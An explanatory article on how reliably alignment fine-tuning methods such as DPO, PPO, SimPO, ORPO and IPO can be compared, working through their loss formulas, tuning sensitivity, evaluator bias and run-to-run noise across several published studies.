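# How reliable are comparisons between methods for aligning language models by fine-tuning?

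## What is being compared when two alignment methods are compared?

A language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first train it to predict a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues documents fluently, but it does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or decline harmful requests. Alignment fine-tuning trains the model further so that its outputs score better on human preference or another measure of quality, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is right.

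Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for this step, and a paper that introduces one usually includes a table in which the new method scores higher than earlier ones. But two rows in the table can differ in many ways besides the method, and each score has its own sources of error.

### From base model to preference pairs

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual sequence, which starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the base model is trained to reproduce good example answers. The SFT model then generates two answers to each of many prompts, and human labellers mark the one they prefer. A prompt $x$ with its preferred answer $y_w$ and its rejected answer $y_l$ makes one preference pair. The alignment method starts from the SFT model and uses these pairs to produce the final model.

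A model can do the labelling instead of people. For some runs, *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) had the SFT model write five answers to each prompt, scored them with a ranking model, and kept the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as the pair.

To turn such choices into something a computer can maximise, most methods rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

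$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. It is often a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the collected pairs, which makes the labellers' choices as probable as possible.

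This is already a simplification. Some people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and labellers disagree because of lasting differences in taste. One score per answer cannot represent either, and the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists both as violations of the model.

With a reward in hand, the standard aim is to raise it without letting the model drift too far from where it began:

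$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model being trained and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the output distribution of $\pi$ has moved from that of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is the average of $\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over answers sampled from $\pi$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on answers like those of the SFT model and may score unfamiliar answers inaccurately. Without the penalty, training can raise the learned score while real quality falls, which is called overoptimization.

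### Learning from sampled answers

Reinforcement learning optimizes this objective directly. During training, the model generates answers, something scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Methods that sample answers during training are called online, and methods that train on a fixed set of answers collected beforehand are called offline. When the scores come from a reward model trained on human preferences, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

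The long-standing default is proximal policy optimization (PPO). After the model has written an answer, the training code takes the reward model's score and subtracts $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the answer's share of the KL penalty. A further network, the value network, estimates how much reward to expect from each unfinished answer. The gap between what a token led to and what the value network expected is the token's advantage $A$, and the update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. To keep any one update small, PPO maximises

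$$\min\big(qA,\;\mathrm{clip}(q,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $q$ is the ratio of the token's new probability to its probability before the update. Once $q$ has moved more than $\epsilon$ in the profitable direction, moving it further earns nothing. All this means keeping several networks in memory, and PPO has a reputation for instability.

REINFORCE, a much older algorithm, has no value network or clipping. It scales the gradient of $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ by the reward $r$ of the whole answer. Raw rewards make these updates very noisy, so the common version scales by $r-b$ instead, where the baseline $b$ estimates the expected reward for that prompt.

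Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) calculates its baseline from the model's own samples. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Implementations often divide this difference by the group's spread. For example, if one of four attempts at a maths problem is right and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25. Before any such division, the correct attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the advantages are zero and the problem contributes nothing to the reward part of the update.

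A simpler family of methods also samples answers but then uses ordinary supervised training. In best-of-N cloning, the model writes N answers, a reward model picks the highest-scoring one, and the model trains on that answer as if it were a human demonstration. Rejection sampling optimization (RSO) filters candidates by a probabilistic rule that tends to discard the less preferred, and trains on what remains. Best-of-N can also be used without training. Rafailov and colleagues used it this way as a baseline, drawing up to 128 answers for each test prompt and returning the one with the highest score. This baseline is strong but takes a lot of compute, since the model would have to generate N answers for every user request.

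### Learning directly from the pairs

Direct alignment algorithms drop both the separate reward model and the sampling loop, and train on preference pairs with a single loss. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, is the model for the rest. Its derivation is short. For any reward $r$, the KL-regularised objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

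The best model is the reference model with its answers reweighted by reward, and $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it runs over every possible answer. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Write $\rho_w$ for $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$, the change in the preferred answer's log-probability since training began, and $\rho_l$ for the same quantity for the rejected answer, with $\pi_\theta$ the model in training. Fitting the observed preferences by maximum likelihood then gives the DPO loss:

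$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\rho_w-\rho_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −42 and the rejected one −40, so it initially favours the rejected answer. Partway through training, the log-probabilities are −40 and −43. Then $\rho_w=+2$ and $\rho_l=-3$, a gap of 5. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss falls from $-\log\sigma(0)=0.69$ at the start to $-\log\sigma(0.5)=0.47$. The weight on the gradient falls from 0.5 to $\sigma(-0.5)=0.38$, so pairs that the model already orders correctly count for less.

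The loss depends only on the gap. If the two log-probabilities had fallen to −43 and −46, both answers would be less likely than before, but the gap would still be 5 and the loss still 0.47.

DPO and PPO therefore share a theoretical optimum, but they do not necessarily produce the same model. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during training, and real training stops before reaching that solution. In a test on film reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, although both methods were optimizing the same objective.

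The best-known successors each alter one or two parts of the DPO loss.

- Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces the logistic curve with a squared error around a fixed target gap. DPO's loss never quite reaches zero, so when labellers always prefer the same answer training can widen the gap without limit; as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) explains, IPO's motive was to stop this overfitting.
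- SimPO removes the reference model, uses the average log-probability per token as the reward, and demands that the preferred answer lead by a margin $\gamma$.
- Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), from Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, needs no pairs. Each answer carries a label of good or bad, and the loss compares its $\rho$ with a reference point $z_0$, an estimate of how far the model has moved overall.
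- Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), from Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, merges SFT and preference training into one stage: it adds to the SFT loss a penalty on the odds of the rejected answer relative to the preferred one.

The table applies all five to the invented pair. The preferred answer is assumed to have 40 tokens and the rejected one 43, so both have an average log-probability of exactly −1 per token. In the formulas, $\bar\ell$ is that average, $n$ is the number of tokens, and $o$ is the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ with $p=e^{\bar\ell}$.

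| Loss | Formula | Settings | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta(\rho_w-\rho_l))$ | $\beta=0.1$ | 0.47 |
| IPO | $(\rho_w-\rho_l-\frac{1}{2\beta})^2$ | $\beta=0.1$ | 0 |
| SimPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta\bar\ell_w-\beta\bar\ell_l-\gamma)$, where $\bar\ell=\frac{1}{n}\log\pi_\theta$ | $\beta=2$, $\gamma=1$ | 1.31 |
| KTO | $\lambda_D[1-\sigma(\beta(\rho_w-z_0))]+\lambda_U[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-\rho_l))]$ | $\beta=0.1$, $z_0=0$, $\lambda_D=\lambda_U=1$ | 0.88 |
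| ORPO | $-\bar\ell_w-\lambda\log\sigma(o_w-o_l)$ | $\lambda=0.1$ | 1.07 |

The values are on different scales, so their sizes can't be compared across rows. The methods differ in how they push the model to change. Under IPO, the loss for this pair is already at its minimum because the gap of 5 is exactly the target. Widening the gap to 8 would raise the IPO loss to 9 but lower the DPO loss further, to 0.37. Under SimPO, the preferred answer still has none of the lead that the margin requires. The rejected answer began slightly likelier per token (an average log-probability of −0.93 against −1.05), and training has only brought the two level, which lowers the loss from 1.49 to 1.31. Experiments are needed to determine whether these differences in mechanism produce better or worse models.

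### One name, several recipes

A method's name identifies the training procedure less precisely than these formulas suggest. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared seventeen algorithms, including an online version of DPO that gathered new preferences during training, whereas Meng and colleagues trained DPO on fixed pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues included a "PPO" that never samples from the model and replaces the learned reward with +1 for every preferred answer and −1 for every rejected one. They acknowledge that the name is somewhat imprecise. Pooling "DPO versus PPO" results across papers may therefore combine quite different experiments.

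A comparison between two methods also includes the training stages before them. ORPO in its original form starts from the base model, while DPO starts from an SFT model, so comparing the two as published also tests whether a separate SFT stage helps. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, addressed this by giving ORPO a separate SFT stage and a $\beta$ parameter, which the original lacks. These changes make the losses comparable, but they also mean that the ORPO in the main comparison differs slightly from the original method.

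Comparisons also depend on the training settings, or hyperparameters, chiefly the learning rate (the size of each update) and $\beta$. Using the same values for every method is often unfair. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO's best learning rate is usually two to ten times DPO's, yet in most of their experiments they gave every method the DPO default to match earlier work. Sharing a value of $\beta$ is a bigger problem, because $\beta$ multiplies different quantities in different methods. In DPO it multiplies a change in the log-probability of a whole answer. In SimPO it multiplies an average log-probability per token, a much smaller number, so Meng and colleagues recommend values between 2.0 and 2.5. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), a controlled study of some 240 training runs, lists a single $\beta$ of 0.1 in its set-up. If that value also applied to SimPO,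 it may partly explain the study's poor SimPO results on small models.

The result of a comparison can depend heavily on the recipe. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, Hong and colleagues measured a win rate of 6.35% for Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, after ORPO and 0.78% after SFT and DPO. Meng and colleagues, using the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, measured 12.2% for ORPO and 12.5% for DPO. Both studies took their preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public collection, but they differ in base model, size, SFT data and tuning, and the two tables don't show which of these differences closed the gap.

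Gorbatovski and colleagues searched at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each method to find its best performance. Spangher and colleagues gave every algorithm the same tuning budget, three values for each of three settings. The first approach measures what a method can do when carefully tuned, while a small fixed budget comes closer to measuring what a developer with little time for tuning will get, so the two approaches can rank methods differently.

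### How researchers score the result

Three kinds of outcome measure appear in nearly all the tables. The simplest is the reward score, which is the mean rating a reward model gives the trained model's answers on held-out prompts. If the same reward model guided the training, the score is a proxy reward, which training raises in place of the quality actually wanted. It shows that the optimisation worked but little else. Hong and colleagues therefore trained with one reward model and assessed the results with a larger one. A gold evaluation is a measure that the study treats as the truth and does not use in training, whether a larger reward model, human judgement or checked answers. Reward scores also need to be reported with the KL divergence from the reference model, because a method can gain a slightly higher reward by moving much further from that model. For this reason, Rafailov and colleagues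 plotted reward against KL divergence in their film-review test instead of reporting a single number.

A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. The judge is sometimes a person and nowadays usually another language model. The number means little without the opponent. On Reddit posts that the models had to summarise, Rafailov and colleagues reported about 61% for DPO and 57% for PPO, but these are wins against human-written summaries, and the four-point gap is a difference between two separate contests. Chat benchmarks fix the opponent and the judge in advance:

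| Benchmark | Prompts | Opponent | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, raw and length-controlled |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | An earlier GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate |
| MT-Bench | 80 | None | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo | Mean rating from 1 to 10 |

The length-controlled rate corrects statistically for judges' tendency to favour long answers. Individual studies often build smaller evaluations. For example, Spangher and colleagues compared each trained model with the SFT model on 200 prompts, using a 7-billion-parameter judge whose accuracy they reported as 70%.

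Exact-match accuracy can be used where answers are checkable. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with 1,319 test problems, a program extracts the final number from the model's answer and compares it with the correct one. The score doesn't depend on a judge's taste, but choosing the extraction rule still takes judgement. Li found that an untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.9% when the program accepted the number wherever it appeared and 10.69% when it required the prescribed format. Under the strict rule, a method that only teaches the format could raise the score by tens of points without improving the model's arithmetic.

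### A simple model of a measured score

The number in a results table is the sum of four things:

$$\text{score}=Q(\text{method};\ \text{task, model size, tuning})+\text{evaluator bias}+\text{run-to-run noise}+\text{sampling error}$$

The first term, $Q$, is the method's expected quality, meaning the average we would measure if we could repeat the training endlessly and evaluate the results perfectly. $Q$ is a function of the kind of task, the model size and the tuning, so a method has no single quality that holds in general. "Tuning" here includes everything from the SFT stage to the learning rate. A table of results samples $Q$ at one or a few combinations of these conditions.

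Evaluator bias is a systematic gap between what a measure rewards and the quality people want. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare DPO summaries with PPO summaries under two different instructions. DPO won 47% of the comparisons when GPT-4 was asked only which summary better covered the important points, and 54% when it was also asked to consider concision. Human judges preferred DPO in 58%. Changing the instructions changed which method won more often, although the models and their settings stayed the same.

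Run-to-run noise comes from random choices in training, such as the order of the data. A number called the training seed fixes these choices, so two runs that differ only in the seed end with different scores. Li reports a standard deviation of 2.01 percentage points for DPO on a 3-billion-parameter model, though this is a rough estimate from only two runs. Sampling error arises because the test prompts are only a sample of those that could have been used. It is much larger with MT-Bench's 80 questions than with GSM8K's 1,319.

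A comparison subtracts one such sum from another, and each term leaves its own difference behind:

$$\text{score}_A-\text{score}_B=\Delta Q+\Delta\text{bias}+\Delta\text{noise}+\Delta\text{sampling}$$

A comparison measures the difference between two methods' scores, so an error that affects both equally cancels. A judge who scores every answer two points too high doesn't change the difference, but a judge who favours long answers does if method A makes answers longer and method B does not. Using the same prompts for both methods removes part of the sampling error, because a hard prompt is hard for both models. Random variation between training runs does not cancel, because it is largely independent for the two methods.

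Suppose a paper reports 24% for method A and 21% for method B, but A gained two points from the judge's bias toward longer responses, one and a half from a lucky seed, and half a point from the choice of prompts. Readers can't see these effects, which total four points, so B is actually better by one point. The reported gap is evidence about the methods only if $\Delta Q$ is larger than anything the other three differences could plausibly add up to. More training runs shrink the noise term and more test prompts shrink the sampling term, but neither reduces the bias.

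## Do different losses on the same preference pairs give different results?

A comparison of losses is easiest to interpret when both training runs start from the same SFT model and use the same preference pairs, so that only the loss differs. Papers that propose a successor to DPO usually present their results as comparisons of this kind.

### The claim that newer losses beat DPO

The best-known claim of a difference comes from Meng and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard.

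In January 2026 Raheja and Pochhi still recommended SimPO as the default for most practitioners. For Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, they report a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 31.5% with SimPO and 25.1% with DPO. They give three reasons for SimPO's lead: averaging over tokens counters the tendency toward long answers, the margin $\gamma$ restrains training, and there is no reference model that could be badly calibrated.

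These reasons are plausible, but the evidence for the lead itself is thin. The survey says that SimPO consistently beats DPO, but cites only the paper that introduced SimPO. The papers it cites beside the Llama 3 scores for PPO and DPO date from 2022 and 2023, before Llama 3 existed, so those scores must come from somewhere else.

### Which losses differ on paper

Raheja and Pochhi also argue that the methods are closely related. They describe DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO, ORPO and GRPO as special cases of one objective, ΨPO, which applies a function $\Psi$ to the scaled gap between the two changes in log-probability:

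$$\mathcal{L}_{\Psi}=\Psi\big(\beta(\rho_w-\rho_l)\big)$$

The theorem covers only three methods. Setting $\Psi(z)=-\log\sigma(z)$ gives DPO, $(z-1)^2$ gives IPO, and $\max(0,1-z)$ gives the earlier method SLiC-HF. The DPO match is exact, but the IPO match requires changing the meaning of $\beta$. The theorem's IPO loss at $\beta=0.2$ equals 0.04 times the usual IPO loss at $\beta=0.1$. Two papers can therefore use "$\beta$" to mean different things even for the same method.

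The other methods, SimPO, KTO, ORPO and GRPO, don't fit the formula because their losses don't depend only on this gap. SimPO, for example, can give different losses to two pairs with the same gap. In the invented pair used earlier, the gap was 5, the DPO loss 0.47 and the SimPO loss 1.31. If the preferred answer's log-probability had instead gone from −22 to −20, over the same 40 tokens, the gap and the DPO loss would be the same, but the SimPO loss would be 0.69.

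Every loss gives each answer a score $r$, such as $\rho$ in DPO or the log-odds in ORPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues sort the losses more usefully, by whether the loss changes when both answers' scores rise by the same amount.

$$\ell_{\text{pairwise}}=\phi(r_w-r_l)\qquad\qquad \ell_{\text{pointwise}}=\psi_+(r_w)+\psi_-(r_l)$$

A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding the same amount to both leaves it unchanged. DPO, IPO, SimPO and the preference term of ORPO are all pairwise. A pointwise loss separately pushes the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down, so the same shift can change it. The study's four pointwise losses are ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning), NCA, APO-Zero and Cal-DPO.

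The pairwise losses differ mostly in how they build the score $r$. If $r$ were a free number, DPO, ORPO and SimPO without its margin would be the same loss. SimPO's score is a version of DPO's that averages over tokens and uses a reference model that gives every token the same probability. The reference then contributes the same constant to both answers, so it cancels.

ORPO and ASFT make a natural experiment, because they share a score and differ only in how they use it. Write $p$ for the exponential of an answer's average log-probability per token. Then

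$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}}=-\log p_w-\log(1-p_l)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}}+\log\big(p_w(1-p_l)+p_l(1-p_w)\big)$$

for the preference terms alone. The identity is correct. In the original invented pair both values of $p$ are 0.37, the ASFT loss is 1.46, the extra term is −0.77, and the sum is the expected 0.69. The extra term is never positive, so ASFT is an upper bound on ORPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues prove this on the condition that $p_w+p_l\le 1$, which per-token averages can violate, but the bound holds without it.

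Their inference that minimising ASFT automatically minimises ORPO is too strong, because training can lower the ASFT loss while raising the ORPO loss. If training moves $p_w$ from 0.2 to 0.5 and $p_l$ from 0.1 to 0.4, the ASFT loss falls from 1.71 to 1.20. The ORPO loss rises from 0.37 to 0.51, because the ratio of the two answers' odds falls from 2.25 to 1.5.

Cal-DPO's label is not exact, because its loss is a hybrid of a pairwise DPO term and two squared terms that pull each score toward its own target. The label still fits in practice. At the value of $\beta$ that worked best for Cal-DPO on the 8-billion-parameter model, the targets are 1,667 units of log-probability away, so the squared terms dominate the pairwise one.

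### What tuning does to the ranking

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested all eight losses in the same pipeline. For the chat experiments, they took base Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, and trained each on UltraChat (about 208,000 dialogues) and then for one pass on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They scored the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. In a second experiment, the 3B Llama summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared 500 summaries with reference summaries. In a third, they trained Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on maths solutions and checked the final answers on six benchmarks.

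Two preliminary results show how much a method's published rank can depend on its training recipe. The first concerns the SFT stage. With UltraFeedback as the only training data, one-stage ORPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on the 8B Llama, far behind DPO at 23.4%. Moving ORPO's SFT term into a separate stage beforehand raised its win rate to 24.1%, about equal to DPO's.

The second result is that tuning $\beta$ improves ORPO and ASFT, which originally lacked this parameter and so in effect fixed it at 1. On the Reddit task, tuning it raised ORPO's win rate by 7.0 points and ASFT's by 43.4. ASFT reached 87.2%, so at $\beta=1$ it must have been near 44%, not far above the SFT model's 35.6%. On the 8B chat task, length-controlled win rate rose by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. Some published gaps between DPO and competing methods are smaller than these gains.

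No single value of $\beta$ would have served, as the best values for five of the losses show:

| Loss | Summaries, Llama 3B | Chat, Llama 3B | Chat, Llama 8B | Chat, Mistral 7B | Maths, Qwen 7B | Maths, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| IPO | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| SimPO | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| ORPO | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
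| ASFT | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The best hyperparameter value varies by a factor of 33 for DPO and by a factor of 700 for ORPO. A paper that uses the common value of 0.1 for DPO on a chat task may therefore be comparing its new method with a poorly tuned DPO.

Small values of $\beta$ also help to explain why tuned losses perform alike. Under DPO with $\beta=0.003$, a pair whose gap has grown to 50 still gets 93% of the gradient weight it had at the start. Under IPO with $\beta=0.001$, it still gets 90%. At these settings, both losses push to widen the gap with nearly constant strength, at least until gaps reach the hundreds, so the different shapes of the losses have little effect.

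### Pairwise and pointwise losses after tuning

After tuning, most of the losses performed almost equally well on the Reddit summaries. Seven of the eight had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6%, a spread of 12 summaries out of 500, and ASFT trailed at 87.2%. APO-Zero, a pointwise loss, had the highest win rate. This is weak evidence that the losses are equally good, because when nearly every method wins about 90% of the time, there is little room for differences to show.

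The 3B chat results were mixed. The pairwise losses led by an average of 0.5 points on AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled rate and 1.4 on Arena-Hard, and the two groups tied on MT-Bench. On the 8B model the groups came apart:

| Loss | Type | AlpacaEval 2, best run | AlpacaEval 2, mean of top three settings | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | Pairwise | 28.25 | 25.67 | 20.9 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 28.18 | 27.07 | 19.1 |
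| SimPO | Pairwise | 27.65 | 26.99 | 21.5 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 26.82 | 26.16 | 19.0 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 23.21 | 22.51 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 23.19 | 22.75 | 15.2 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 23.15 | 22.52 | 17.3 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 20.82 | 20.26 | 13.5 |

The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates. Every pairwise loss beats every pointwise loss in all three columns, but the ranking among the pairwise losses is not very reliable. Within that group, ORPO has the best single run but the worst average over its top three settings. On Mistral, the pairwise losses also beat the pointwise ones, but the top loss depended on the benchmark. IPO beat SimPO by 1.5 points on AlpacaEval 2, while SimPO beat IPO by 6.4 points on Arena-Hard.

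The "std" beside each AlpacaEval 2 score in the published tables measures the uncertainty from having only 805 prompts, not the variation between repeated training runs. At a win rate of 20%, 805 yes-or-no verdicts would have a standard error of 1.4 points, and the printed figure is 1.2. At 5.4%, the standard error would be 0.8 and the printed figure is 0.7. The printed figures are a little smaller because AlpacaEval 2 uses graded verdicts. For maths, Gorbatovski and colleagues averaged over four decoding seeds, which fix the random choices a finished model makes when it generates answers. They report no repeated training with the same settings.

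The runs were not repeated, so the best available check on luck is the average over each method's top three settings. The lowest pairwise average is 25.67 and the highest pointwise average is 22.75, so the gap between the two groups does not depend on one lucky run per method. Unequal searching doesn't explain the gap either, because it should have favored the pointwise losses. Each method's reported score is the highest in its grid, so a method with more runs has more chances of a lucky high score. On the 8B model, the listed grids come to about 112 runs for the pointwise losses and 67 for the pairwise ones, including only seven for SimPO.

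Gorbatovski and colleagues also ran a permutation test. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, and the p-value is the fraction of these divisions for which the difference between group averages is at least as large as the real one. When the four pairwise losses take the top four places, only the real division qualifies, so $p=1/70=0.014$. This is the smallest value the test can produce, and it is the same whether the groups are a tenth of a point or fifty points apart. The 8B model gave 0.014 on all four measures, but these results are not independent because they come from the same eight trained models.

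Holding the score fixed and changing only how the loss uses it gives better evidence. ORPO and ASFT use the same score, and ORPO beat ASFT by 7.4 points on the 8B model. Gorbatovski and colleagues also built pairwise and pointwise versions of two other scores, one of them from the AlphaPO method. Averaged over the six maths benchmarks, the pairwise versions won by 0.2 and 0.3 points at 7B, and by 2.4 and 0.9 points at 14B.

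The two groups separate less consistently on maths than on chat. At 14B they separate cleanly on MATH500 and AMC23, two sets of competition problems. But on GSM8K the pointwise Cal-DPO scored highest, at 87.6%, just ahead of DPO at 87.3%, and on Minerva, another benchmark, SimPO came last.

### Why pairwise losses might win

Gorbatovski and colleagues explain the split by what they call prompt bias, the average score a model gives to all the answers to one prompt. This average affects a pointwise loss but not a pairwise one, because a pointwise loss trains the model to give preferred answers high scores and rejected answers low scores in absolute terms. If both answers to a prompt have high scores, a pointwise loss keeps pushing the rejected answer's score down even when the model already ranks the two correctly.

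They hypothesize that this extra work uses up capacity. A small model on a hard task lacks the capacity to remove the bias, so both kinds of loss do equally well. A large model on an easy task has enough capacity to remove the bias and still learn the harder pairs. A pointwise loss does worse only between these extremes, where removing the bias uses capacity that the model needs for the harder pairs.

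They tested the hypothesis with a small neural network, with one to eight hidden units, that learned to order pairs of numbers. In the biased version, they added 0.9 to both numbers of a pair for half of the prompts. Averaged over 1,000 runs, all the losses were equally accurate without the bias. With the bias, the gap between pairwise and pointwise losses was clearest at about three hidden units and disappeared above four. On the real 8B model, scores trained with pairwise losses kept more prompt bias than those trained with pointwise losses, which fits the hypothesis, but the 3B results were mixed.

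This shows that the mechanism can produce such a pattern, but it is weaker evidence that it did so in the language models. Gorbatovski and colleagues matched the experiments to the toy network's sizes because the results looked similar, and no separate measure establishes that 3B chat training is "hard", 3B summarisation "easy" and 8B chat training "intermediate". Because the hypothesis can explain any tie by calling the task either too easy or too hard, it is difficult to refute until someone measures difficulty in advance.

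### Twenty variants at default settings

Li took the opposite approach in a single-author preprint of March 2026: many losses, repeated runs and no tuning for individual methods. He trained DPO and 19 variants on a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters that already followed instructions, five times each. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at GSM8K training problems, and the score was accuracy on the GSM8K test. The main rows are:

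| Loss | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62 | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.48 | 2.11 | +0.71 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.68 | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two methods were equal. With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, we would expect about one false positive even if all the methods were equal, so Li divided the threshold by 19, to 0.0026. At that threshold, no variant is significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO is significantly worse.

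This doesn't show that the variants equal DPO, because with only five runs each, real gains of several points could go undetected. Li concludes that the choice of loss is worth about one point, but his table doesn't support that. Eleven of the 19 variants have higher means than DPO, and the best leads by four points. Li also reports that a bug in the data order made the final training loss identical across all five seeds for 12 of the 20 loss functions, yet oddly, accuracy varies across seeds for all 20.

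ORPO's first place may not be due to its preference loss. Standard ORPO includes an SFT term, and at this size plain SFT on correct solutions scored 54.4% in Li's main comparison, about the same as ORPO. But in Gorbatovski's chat experiments, adding the SFT term back to ORPO after a separate SFT stage cut the win rate from 24.1% to 13.4%.

A smaller comparison by Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, gave a similar result to Li's. They trained models to write Amazon reviews in a given user's style and scored them by word overlap with the user's real reviews. IPO, KTO, ORPO and a variant called CPO did not consistently beat DPO. KTO came closest, while IPO scored less than half as high as DPO on one measure for music reviews. That low score is hard to reconcile with IPO's high rank after tuning on chat tasks, but Jin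 and colleagues call their comparison preliminary.

### Why SimPO does well in one study and worst in the other

On the 8B chat task, SimPO scored 0.8 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.5 points higher on Arena-Hard, but it ranked last in Li's sweep. Both studies compared losses on shared data, so the disagreement probably comes from the settings, the task and the model.

Li writes that the variants ran at their published defaults, but he lists $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.5$ for SimPO, while Meng and colleagues recommended a $\beta$ of at least 2. He probably used the listed values in the sweep too, since SimPO scored 38.2% there and 38.7% in his main comparison at the same size.

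At those values, the loss keeps pushing apart pairs that the model already ranks correctly, with no reference model to limit the change. The ratio $\gamma/\beta$ sets the target for the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one, in log-probability per token. The recommended ratio of 0.5 corresponds to a per-token probability about 1.6 times as high as the rejected answer's. Li's ratio of 5 corresponds to one about 150 times as high, which almost no pair can reach. As the lead grows from zero to one unit per token, SimPO's gradient weight falls from 0.73 to 0.27 with $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, but only from 0.62 to 0.60 with Li's values.

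DPO did not have this disadvantage, because Li's $\beta$ of 0.1 is exactly the value that Gorbatovski and colleagues found best for DPO on maths with the 7B Qwen model. Their best value for SimPO was 20, which is 200 times Li's. AlphaPO's result also fits this explanation. AlphaPO's score turns into SimPO's as its parameter $\alpha$ approaches zero, and AlphaPO came second from last in the sweep. After tuning on maths at 7B, it came within a point of DPO on average across the six benchmarks.

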